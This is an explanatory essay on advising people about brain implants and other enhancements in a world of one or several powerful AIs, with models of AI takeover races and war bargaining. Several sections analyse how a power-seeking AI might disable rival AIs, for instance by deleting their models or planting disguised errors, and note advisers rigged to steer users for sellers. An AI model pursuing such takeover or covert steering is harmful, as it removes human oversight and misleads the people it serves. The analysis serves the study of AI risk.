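# Human enhancement and oversight in a world of many competing AI systems

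## What is a world of many AIs, and why does it matter for human enhancement?

Discussions of advanced artificial intelligence usually start from one of two scenarios. In the first, a single AI system, or whoever directs it, ends up controlling the whole world. In the second, several powerful systems coexist and none can overrule the rest. The outcome matters for human enhancement, which is the use of drugs, genetic techniques, implants and similar means to raise a person's capacities above their ordinary level. Someone considering a serious change to her own brain will want advice. The number of independent powers in the world affects how many advisers she has, whose interests they serve, and whether any of them can make the decision for her.

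### Singletons

A world under one authority is usually called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with a single member. He used it in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, in which Bostrom includes taxation and the allocation of territory.

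A world is a singleton if one authority has the final say, however many minds it contains. A million AI systems could run the world's firms, hospitals and laboratories, each with its own aims, and the world would still be a singleton if one authority could stop any of them and did so when they broke its rules. Three AI systems with no authority above them would not be a singleton, even if they got along well. Bostrom compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democratic state, full of independent agents who pursue different goals, and he accepts that the inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide what it does. A superintelligent machine (one that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field) could also be a singleton, and people might hardly notice it from day to day, perhaps because it guaranteed security and left everything else alone.

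The agency could also be a human government, such as a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom's broad sense of the term even covers cases with no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those cultures would together count as one agency. This stretches the term a long way, but it is useful for classifying groups of AI systems. Three AI systems from three companies would be one agency under this definition if their goals had fully converged. A binding agreement between rivals would have the same effect if somebody could enforce it against all of them.

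According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races and evolutionary pressures that lead somewhere terrible. Those pressures bear directly on enhancement. If people had to alter themselves merely to keep up with others who had done so, a singleton could change the terms of the competition, which no single actor in a divided world could do. The risk is that a singleton's mistakes could affect everyone. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, some of its people leave, and other states remain as examples of how things might have gone. Similarly, if one bloc pushed a harmful implant on its population, the other blocs would still contain people without it, so the results could be compared. A singleton would have to preserve such a comparison group on purpose. Bostrom thinks a good one might, by keeping up a variety of societies within itself.

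### Multipolar worlds

*Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. Such a scenario may arise on its own or because people arrange it for safety. In a multipolar world, several powerful actors coexist and none can overrule the rest. These actors may be AI systems or the people and institutions that direct them. Predicting what happens in such a world requires knowing both what each actor wants and how the actors interact.

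The best way to study how competing AI systems interact depends a good deal on how many there are. When there are only a few rivals, each one watches the others, and game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) is the natural tool. For example, three developers might each have to decide whether to release an implant before the safety trials end. Each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other two to do, and all the combinations fit in a small table.

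AI systems might become very numerous, perhaps by copying themselves for as long as there is energy and hardware to run on. Their possible moves would then be too many to list in a table, and hardly any single system's choice would matter. Economics and evolutionary theory describe this situation better, since the interesting facts are about prices, wages and which kinds of system multiply. *Superintelligence 17* describes one such case, in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly under little regulation and strong property rights. Wages fall to around the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital receive all the income. If new minds draw on a common pool of resources, their number probably grows until the resources run short, and no one has to intend any of these outcomes.

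These two forms are the ends of a sliding scale, but they look quite different to someone who wants advice. With three advisers, she can find out who owns each one and what the owner stands to gain. With a million, she can only reason about what sort of adviser tends to prosper, which might be the accurate sort or the sort that tells people what they like to hear.

### Decisive strategic advantage

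A multipolar world can turn into a singleton if one actor gets far enough ahead to have a decisive strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a technology confers this advantage depends on the circumstances, so one that would have let an actor conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction. An actor with a weapon that could wreck civilisation might still be unable to rule it, because ruling may require a position that no present or future attack could dislodge. Several actors could therefore each be able to ruin everybody else while the world remained multipolar.

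Having the advantage is also different from being a singleton. Whoever has the advantage could decline to use it, and a singleton could form by treaty with nobody in the lead. Researchers disagree about whether any AI project could stay ahead of its rivals long enough to gain the advantage.

### Alignment and oversight

Whether one AI rules or many coexist, people need some way of knowing that the systems work in their favour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that, depending on the context, those humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This distinction matters a lot when developers compete, because a system can serve its developer faithfully and its user badly, which makes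 it aligned with one and misaligned with the other. For a person who consults an AI system, the relevant sense of alignment is how closely its goals match hers.

Oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a narrower notion, control, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, for instance by adjusting or halting it. Someone can have control in this sense but lack oversight, because a person who can switch a system off may not know when to do so if she doesn't understand its work.

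AI systems are commonly overseen by keeping a "human in the loop", where a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. But people tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias. For example, a patient who signs her own consent form is in the loop, but her approval provides very little oversight if she signs whatever her AI adviser recommends.

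### What counts as an enhancement

Philosophers usually use "enhancement" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, where it can mean any improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) defines it in the standard way as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. By this definition, whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. An implant that restores a stroke patient's memory is treatment, but the same implant would be an enhancement if it improved a healthy person's memory. According to the encyclopedia, developers can therefore almost always point to a medical use to justify researching a device or bringing it to market.

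Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, also distinguish enhancements from tools. A calculator is a tool because it multiplies correctly without making its owner better at arithmetic. An enhancement has to change how the person herself functions, by raising an ability above the normal range or adding one that people normally lack. An AI adviser therefore counts as a tool, at least as long as it stays outside her head.

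Four kinds of enhancement matter most here:

- Drugs can raise strength and endurance, and some people take them in the hope of better memory, mood or concentration.
- Genetic selection chooses among embryos by their genes, while genetic editing alters the genes themselves.
- Brain-computer interfaces connect a brain directly to a computer, through implanted electrodes or through sensors outside the skull, and the "bi-directional" type can stimulate the brain as well as read it.
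- Uploading, which is hypothetical, would scan a brain and run a working emulation of it on a computer.

Enhancements differ in how easily they can be reversed. A person can stop taking a drug, but electrodes are harder to undo because implants can cause lasting harm. Erler and Müller list scarring, haemorrhage, infection and brain damage among the risks. An upload that destroyed the original brain would be irreversible. Even a successful enhancement can leave a person worse off overall, because improving one capacity may not improve the person's life as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a longer life with a prolonged period of frailty.

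### The advice problem

Deep upgrades change how people think or what they care about. The advice problem is that the people who most need guidance about these upgrades are badly placed to check the guidance they get.

A company offers a healthy woman a memory implant. Surgeons would place electrodes in her brain, and software would help her store and retrieve what she learns. She is free to refuse. Before she decides, she can consult three AI systems, each from a rival developer and far better at neuroscience than she is. One of the developers has a stake in the company that makes the implant.

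The financial stake is the least speculative part of this account. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* announced that OpenAI was investing in a start-up that works on brain-computer interfaces, and would collaborate with it on AI models for its research. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* puts the whole funding round at $252 million, citing Bloomberg, and says OpenAI's share is unknown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. None of this is evidence that OpenAI's systems slant their answers about implants, but anyone who asks those systems about brain-computer interfaces is already asking about a technology in which OpenAI has money.

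Could the woman simply work out the answer for herself? Her lack of expertise is one obstacle, and there may be a worse one. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, argue that a rational and informed choice to enhance oneself is sometimes impossible in principle. Their argument has three premises:

1. A choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she considers enough information of the relevant kind.
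2. Before a transformative experience, she cannot get that information.
3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences, or lead to them.

For the first premise, they imagine a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible must pick one of two closed boxes. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, and the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one. She has plenty of information, but none of it helps her choose until the host reveals that purple boxes always hold the larger prize. The woman offered the implant might be in a similar position. She can read about infection rates and recall scores for weeks and still not know what living with the implant would be like, or how much she would value it.

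The term "transformative experience" comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of durian, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*. Others change her core preferences and even what it is like to be her. Parenthood is the standard example. Other parents can describe their own lives, but they cannot tell her what it will be like to be herself with a child. If getting the implant is such an experience, neither the three AI systems nor a thousand earlier patients can tell a new patient what living with it will be like for her.

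The argument depends mostly on that "if". The second premise is true by definition, as Lyreskog and McKeown acknowledge, so the dispute is about which enhancements are transformative. They contrast such enhancements with learning to swim. Nobody knows beforehand what swimming feels like, but the choice to learn can be perfectly rational because it is easy to watch other people swim and the risk is fairly low. An implant that helped the woman remember names would probably be like swimming. One that changed which events in her life she recalls vividly, and with them what she regrets and whom she forgives, might well be transformative. *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* examines neurotechnology in these terms. People probably can't tell from a device's specifications whether it would be transformative. Advisers can still explain the surgical risk and the measured gains in recall,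 which matter whatever the implant turns out to feel like.

On those facts, the best adviser may be an AI that is cleverer than she is. Erler and Müller point out that such advice can be poor because of bad design or inflated claims, or because the seller has deliberately programmed the system to steer users towards whatever suits the seller or its business partners. They suggest certification, reviews by users and experts, and a detailed justification for every recommendation. These would help, but a justification protects her only as far as she can follow it, and a much cleverer system might be able to write a convincing one for either answer. Erler and Müller also wonder whether people will consult several AI advisers with different specialities and balance their advice. They note that this depends partly on whether highly capable AI systems can coexist stably.

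Suppose she accepts the implant, and a year later she is glad she did. She may have chosen well, but she is judging the implant with it already in her head, and it may have turned her into someone who approves of it. The same doubt applies to every satisfaction survey of earlier patients.

Under a singleton, she would have one final authority to ask. Other advisers might exist, but the singleton could forbid the implant, require it, or leave the choice to her. If its goals matched hers, this would solve much of her problem. Otherwise, she would have no independent power to appeal to, and the singleton would never have to accept correction because it could prevent every threat to its supremacy.

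In the multipolar world she has three advisers and no final authority. Suppose the system from the developer with the stake recommends the implant, another recommends waiting five years, and the third advises against it. They cannot all be right, and the disagreement alone doesn't show her which is wrong. She could discount the first system's advice, but its developer may also have the best data on the device. Economists have worked out conditions under which competition between biased experts brings out the truth, and she would need to know whether her advisers meet them. None of the three can stop the company from selling the implant to her colleagues.

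## Will there be one dominant AI or several?

The woman deciding about a memory implant can compare three rival advisers only if three rival projects survive long enough to build them, and there is an old argument that they won't. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers added that this would probably happen in one project first, and that this project would then become a singleton.

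### How a small lead could grow

The argument for a single winner has four steps:

1. AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems.
2. Better systems do this work faster, so the project in front also improves fastest.
3. A lead of a few weeks or months therefore grows into an enormous gap in capability.
4. The leader uses that gap to disable its rivals before they can catch up.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has said that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). The leading AI would also have a motive to disable its rivals, since almost any goal is easier to reach when nobody can interfere. The quickest way to do this is probably a cyberattack. An AI with access to a rival's computers could delete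 the rival's models, or plant errors small enough to pass for ordinary bugs.

A lead only grows in this way if it is long compared with the time one round of self-improvement takes. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with the second eight weeks behind, and each round doubles a system's capability. If a round takes sixteen weeks, the leader is half a round ahead, which makes it about 1.4 times as capable as its rival for as long as both keep doubling. If a round takes one week, the leader is eight doublings ahead and 256 times as capable. If returns diminish from round to round, the follower closes the gap, but if they increase, even a short lead can keep widening.

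Early proponents of the argument often imagined rounds of improvement lasting seconds or hours, because they pictured a program rewriting its own code at processor speed. Today developers mostly improve a system by training a successor, and a training run commonly takes three to six months. They also need chips, buildings and electricity, which they can add only as fast as construction allows. A project with a seven-week lead would not finish one round before its rival began the same one.

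Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts this limit into a formula. He asks what happens to a small extra gain in AI research ability, and he gives it a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists do for an infection:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The gain compounds from one development cycle to the next if R is above one and fades if R is below one. More money and chips speed up research, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change R or let an advantage grow by more than a factor of R per cycle. With R at 2 and a cycle of half a year, an early advantage at most doubles every six months. It could still grow sixteenfold in two years, but rivals and governments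 would have those two years to notice. In this model, R also drops back below one as a line of research runs out of easy improvements.

The cycle may get shorter. An AI system includes software around its trained network, and engineers (or the AI itself) can rewrite that software in an afternoon. Future systems might also learn on the job, as people do. A cycle that relied on these methods could be much faster than one that needs a training run each time, though it's unclear how far such improvements would go.

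Another problem with the argument is that the leader may not be able to keep its improvements to itself. *Paths to singleton*, an online essay about the routes to a single winner, gives three reasons why leading projects might stay close together. A project may make the most money by renting out its AI, which rivals can then use to improve their own. Secrets leak, and copying something that works is quicker than discovering it. There may also be a point beyond which extra intelligence isn't worth the resources it takes, so that projects end up at about the same level. A leader could still pull ahead by giving up the rental income and putting all of its AI's work into self-improvement.

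Leakage between laboratories makes a large difference in Burtsev's model. Suppose there are two identical laboratories, and a gain in either one has a reproduction number of 0.7 at home and 0.4 in the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can, because a gain shared by both has a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The gap between them has a reproduction number of only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it fades. AI research as a whole could therefore accelerate a great deal without any one laboratory pulling away. But in Burtsev's own simulation of three secretive laboratories that exchange little, the laboratories gradually diverge. He chose his numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones directly.

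### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Suppose one project does get ahead. Can it disable the others in time? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of this step in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They consider AI systems that plan strategically and seek power, and they reduce the contest to four lengths of time:

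- **Takeoff time** runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is acting freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- **Lag** is how much later the second system begins its takeoff.
- **Attack time** is how long the first system then needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- **Defence time** is how long the second system needs to plan and put up its defence.

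An attack permanently disempowers any rival without a defence in place, while a finished defence stops every attack. One AI wins if it can strike before the second system's defence is ready:

takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag counts against the defender, so the leader wins even if defending is exactly as quick as attacking.

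Bostrom would object to the cancelling, because he thinks the shape of the takeoff matters. In his example, one project has a six-month lead. Each project needs nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI mainly drives its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there after twelve months, when its rival is three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the gap in capability makes no difference by itself, because an attack works if and only if the rival is undefended. Compounding self-improvement can affect the outcome only by changing the lag, the attack time or the defence time.

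Nobody can put exact numbers on these times. One way round this is to ask only which is the longest. Three different times can come in six orders, and four of those settle the matter. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins whatever the lag. If the lag is longer than the attack, the leader wins before its rival has even finished its takeoff. In the other two orders the attack takes longest, and the result depends on whether it also takes longer than the lag and the defence together. For their example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months and attack and defence times of days, with defence taking about half as long as attack:

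| Order, longest first | Does one AI win? | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Yes | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Yes | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Perhaps | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Perhaps | 0.04 |

The four settled orders add up to 0.92, so this person should put the chance of a single winner at 0.92 or higher. The leader might also win in some of the cases that make up the remaining 0.08. But the figure is hardly evidence about the world, because 0.91 of it comes from orders in which the lag is longer than the attack, which the person already believed. The model's structure also favours a single winner. Someone who knew nothing about the three times, and gave each order a probability of one sixth, would still get a lower bound of about 0.67.

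Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's other method is to give each time a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of spread). In one example the lag has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack time 30 and 3, and the defence time 3 and 1. One AI wins if lag plus defence time minus attack time is above zero. If the three times are independent, this quantity follows a bell curve too, and the calculation is short:

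- Its mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12.
- Its standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19, or about 4.36.
- Zero is therefore 12 ÷ 4.36, or about 2.75, standard deviations above the mean.
- The chance of a value that far above the mean is about 0.003.

So a single winner would be very unlikely, with a probability of about 0.003. With a mean lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the probability would be almost 1. Most of the difference comes from the means, but the 0.003 also depends on the narrow spreads. A standard deviation of 3 around an attack time of 30 implies a lot of confidence about something that has never happened. With the original means but standard deviations of 10 for the lag and the attack time, the probability of a single winner would rise to about 0.2.

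### The assumptions that matter most

The model's assumption that most favours the leader is that nobody prepares a defence for the second AI before it finishes its takeoff. In practice, the second AI's developer has security staff and weaker AI systems that could find and fix weaknesses months in advance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders this kind of head start. If the head start were worth 40 days, the leader would have to finish its attack 40 days sooner.

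The relative speed of attack and defence is also uncertain. Drawing on computer security research, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence probably takes longer. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, and each side has time to find one. The attacker gets in unless both sides find the same one, so it has a 99% chance of success. If each side finds half of them, the attacker still almost certainly has one that the defender missed. The defender is safe only once it has fixed nearly all of them. Since that takes a lot of investment, the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend) may favour the defender when both sides spend heavily. It is an open question whether automated searches could get a rich AI project to that point.

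The simple model also makes the leader attack automatically. In a later version each AI weighs up the possible results, and the leader attacks if its chance of victory is higher than this fraction:

(value of not attacking − value of a failed attack) ÷ (value of victory − value of a failed attack)

If the leading AI values victory over its rival at 100, leaving the rival alone at 10 and a failed attack at 0, it will attack whenever its chance of winning is above 10%. If it values leaving the rival alone at 80, it will attack only when that chance is above 80%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think victory would be worth far more to the leader than peace, because a surviving rival could get in its way or overtake it later. They therefore expect attacks unless failure carries a heavy penalty. That seems right for the power-seeking systems they have in mind. An AI that wanted only a limited amount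 of something, or gained a lot from trade with its rivals, would have much less reason to attack.

An AI that isn't sure it is ahead would also be more cautious. It can't see inside every rival laboratory, and if it is second, it leaves itself undefended while it prepares an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that this uncertainty pushes every system towards defending itself.

More rivals also make it harder for one AI to dominate, mainly because the leader has to divide its resources among more attacks and because a crowded field tends to shorten the lag between projects. Having to beat every rival adds little difficulty in itself if they all take equally long to attack and to defend, because an attack quick enough to catch the second project will also catch the third, which started later. The model leaves out bargaining and treats the contest as a single encounter, so we can't use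 it to predict whether projects that survive the start will remain rivals.

### How far apart the projects are now

Current data come closer to measuring the lag than any other quantity in the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

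The seven weeks measure how long a model stays in first place, not how long rivals take to catch up. The leader also changes when a developer replaces its own top model, which has probably happened often. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 put Anthropic in first place for the first time since 2024. The margins can also be tiny, as when Fable 5 scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160.

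The two measures also start and stop at different moments. An AI system's time at the top ends when someone releases a system with a higher score. The lag in the model ends when a second project reaches the level at which the first became dangerous. Time at the top overstates the lag if a rival equals the leader within a week but takes months to beat it. It understates the lag if a developer keeps a much stronger system in its laboratory while a rival overtakes its public one. The dangerous level is the ability to plan and carry out an attack, which a general index measures only indirectly.

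Comparisons between groups of developers avoid some of these problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months, or 8 points, since January. Its earlier estimate was 3 months. The lag is longer in cyber skills, which matter most for an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

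These figures are still imperfect because they are backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different index, measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level an open one has now reached. By this measure, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. The lag corresponds to how long open developers will need to reach 60, which this method does not measure. The second-placed project is also likely to be another closed laboratory, which may be much closer to the leader than any open-weight developer.

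With those reservations, the measurements can still give a sense of scale. Take a lag of 50 days, which is about seven weeks, and a defence time of 20. Several AIs survive only if an attack takes more than 70 days. The table does the same sum for longer lags:

| Stand-in for the lag | Lag in days | Several AIs survive if an attack takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of the index | 50 | 70 days |
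| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 120 | 140 days |
| Chinese models behind American ones | 210 | 230 days |

Uncertainty makes the requirement stricter. Suppose the lag averages 50 days with a standard deviation of 15, the defence time averages 20 days with a standard deviation of 5, and the attack time averages 90 days with a standard deviation of 20. The expected attack time is 20 days longer than the expected lag and defence time combined, but the chance of a single winner is still about 22%.

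Permanently disempowering every serious competitor, in several countries, could well take longer than 70 days. Wiping the files of one badly guarded rival might take a night, but an attack in this model also has to reach the rival's backups and stop its staff from starting again. There is little to base an estimate on, though, for a system far beyond today's.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

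The attack time would probably fall if AI research began to speed itself up. Developers say something like this has started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems, but it also says "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its successor entirely alone.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects AI companies' own figures. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of their research decisions, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These companies have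 an interest in appearing to make rapid progress, and none of the figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and a hundredfold rise is easier when the starting share is tiny.

Cunningham and colleagues also work out when the process would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

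return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a system to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the capability gained from efficiency at about 6.5, which means that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's index. Each point then has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, because seven points at 15% each nearly triple research effort, and the next threefold gain in efficiency requires a tripling.

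Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI tools helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

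However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is rising. In METR (2026), a note from the research organisation METR, two of them call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

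An acceleration could also stall. If two parts of a training process each use half of its computing power, and AI eliminates the computation needed for one of them, the process still needs half as much computing power as before. Some better algorithms deliver their full benefit only in larger training runs, so a leader with excellent ideas might still have to wait for chips. Or AI might improve mainly at work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming, and much less at everything else. That limit wouldn't protect the leader's rivals much, since a computer can probably also check quickly whether an attempt to break into another computer has worked.

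Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration could turn small differences in skill between developers into large differences in power. The Lag-Attack-Defence model suggests one way this could happen, even if AI speeds up attack and defence equally. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 20, and the rival is 50 days behind the leader. The rival's defence is ready on day 70, before the leader's attack, so several AIs survive. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of both. The attack takes 50 days and the defence 10, but a rival following the same path is still 50 days behind. Its defence is not ready until day 60, so the leader's attack succeeds on day 50. With these numbers, any speed-up of more than 1.6 times changes the result.

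If the lag halves as well, to 25 days, the leader needs 50 days against its rival's 35, and the rival survives. The lag could halve if the rival also sped up its research, by renting the leader's AI or copying its methods. A leader that wanted to win would therefore have a good reason to stop selling access to its best system.

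## Would a world of several powerful AIs last?

Suppose several AI projects survive the early contest and none has disabled the others. The Lag-Attack-Defence model ends there, but the survivors would have to coexist for decades while each kept inventing things that might upset the balance of power.

Such a world could end in three ways. One side could conquer the rest. The rivals could destroy each other, which might leave nobody able to rule. Or they could combine into a single power, through a treaty enforceable against all of them or by merging outright. Conquest and combination both lead to a singleton, and fear of war gives rivals a good reason to merge.

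Bostrom argues in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* that a singleton could still form after the transition to machine intelligence, even if that transition left many powers roughly equal. One reason is that there may be a second transition. If the first machine minds were uploads running in dozens of countries, they might design artificial minds far more capable than themselves. Whoever did so first could gain the decisive strategic advantage that nobody gained in the first transition.

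Machine minds may also be easier to organise than people. A large firm spends heavily on making sure its employees act in its interests and don't leak its secrets. An organisation of copies of one mind, all with the same goal, would have much less of this trouble, so it could keep growing well past the size at which a human organisation becomes unmanageable. Bostrom also thinks AI might make treaties easier to monitor and enforce.

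None of this proves that a singleton must form, but the chance that one will have formed grows over time. A singleton that can block every threat to itself may last indefinitely, whereas a multipolar world has to avoid all three endings every year. If the combined risk is 2% a year, the chance of avoiding them for fifty years is about 36%. At 0.2%, it is about 90%. If the risk starts at 2% a year and halves every decade, the world has about a two-thirds chance of staying multipolar for good. A multipolar world can therefore last as long as something keeps reducing the yearly risk.

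### Why a declining power might start a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rivals who calculate carefully would ever fight a war, since wars destroy things that both sides want. If both sides know roughly how a war would divide what they want, they could agree on that division beforehand and avoid the destruction.

Rivals sometimes fail to reach a peaceful settlement because they disagree about who would win a war, and each has a motive to exaggerate its strength. Suppose ten units are at stake and each side would lose 0.1 units by fighting. If both sides put their own chance of winning at 60%, each will demand at least 5.9 units, so no split can satisfy both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to make such disagreements more likely. Nobody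 can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and current tests of them are imprecise. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

Rivals can end up at war even when they agree on all the facts. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has grown, which is known as the commitment problem. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced a wide range of failed bargains to large and rapid shifts in power.

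Take a contest over ten periods, each worth one unit to whoever controls it. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.5 today, but with probability 0.1 from the second period onwards. The winner takes everything that remains, and a war costs each side 0.1. The declining side has two options:

- If it fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 units.
- If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole unit. After that it can only threaten a war worth 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units to itself, so its rival has no reason to offer more. The total is at most 1.8.

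The declining side therefore fights, although a peaceful bargain could leave both sides better off. The rising side also expects only 4.9 units from a war today, so it would gladly promise its rival five of the ten. But once it had handed over the first unit and owed four more, it could fight for 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8 units, while keeping the promise would leave it with 5. The declining side can foresee this, so it can't rely on the promise. Hard bargaining would barely help, because even if the declining side captured everything that both sides would save by avoiding the later war, its total would be only 2 units.

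Bargaining fails here mainly because the shift is so fast. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.1 happened in nine equal steps, the rising side could keep the peace by making a concession each period, starting with 0.9 of a unit. Its rival could still expect 4 units from fighting in the second period, for a total of 4.9, exactly what it would get from a war today. The concessions then shrink each period, and neither side ever gains by attacking. The pace of AI self-improvement could determine which case applies. A lead that grows a little each year leaves room for bargains that a sudden intelligence explosion would rule out.

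The declining side would also choose to wait if it expected a war to do it enough damage. With the original numbers, that damage would have to be worth more than four of the ten units. A nuclear war would probably be that damaging, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive war less likely.

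A world of several powerful AIs may not stay peaceful. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if a rival's AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also help turn a crisis there into a war. And an AI system with backups in safe places might be less deterred by the threat of war than a government that has cities to lose.

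Rivals could also destroy each other without either planning a conquest. Military AI shortens the time people have to decide in a crisis, and a state that fears losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike might let a machine decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. Rendall and colleagues think such systems might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. Fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack even if the fear is unjustified.

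### How the offence-defence balance can shift

The ten-period example took the chance of winning as given. In practice, that chance depends on the offence-defence balance, which can change even if each side always matches the other's spending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

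If two armies on a long border have a hundred soldiers each, the attackers can hardly hold any territory they enter. With ten thousand each, the attackers can mass at one point and advance through a gap, because the defenders are still too few to cover the whole line. With several million each, the defenders can man the whole border and keep reserves behind it.

Software has a similar pattern, as the earlier example of a system with 100 weaknesses shows if each side has the same independent chance of finding any one of them:

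| Chance of finding each weakness | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

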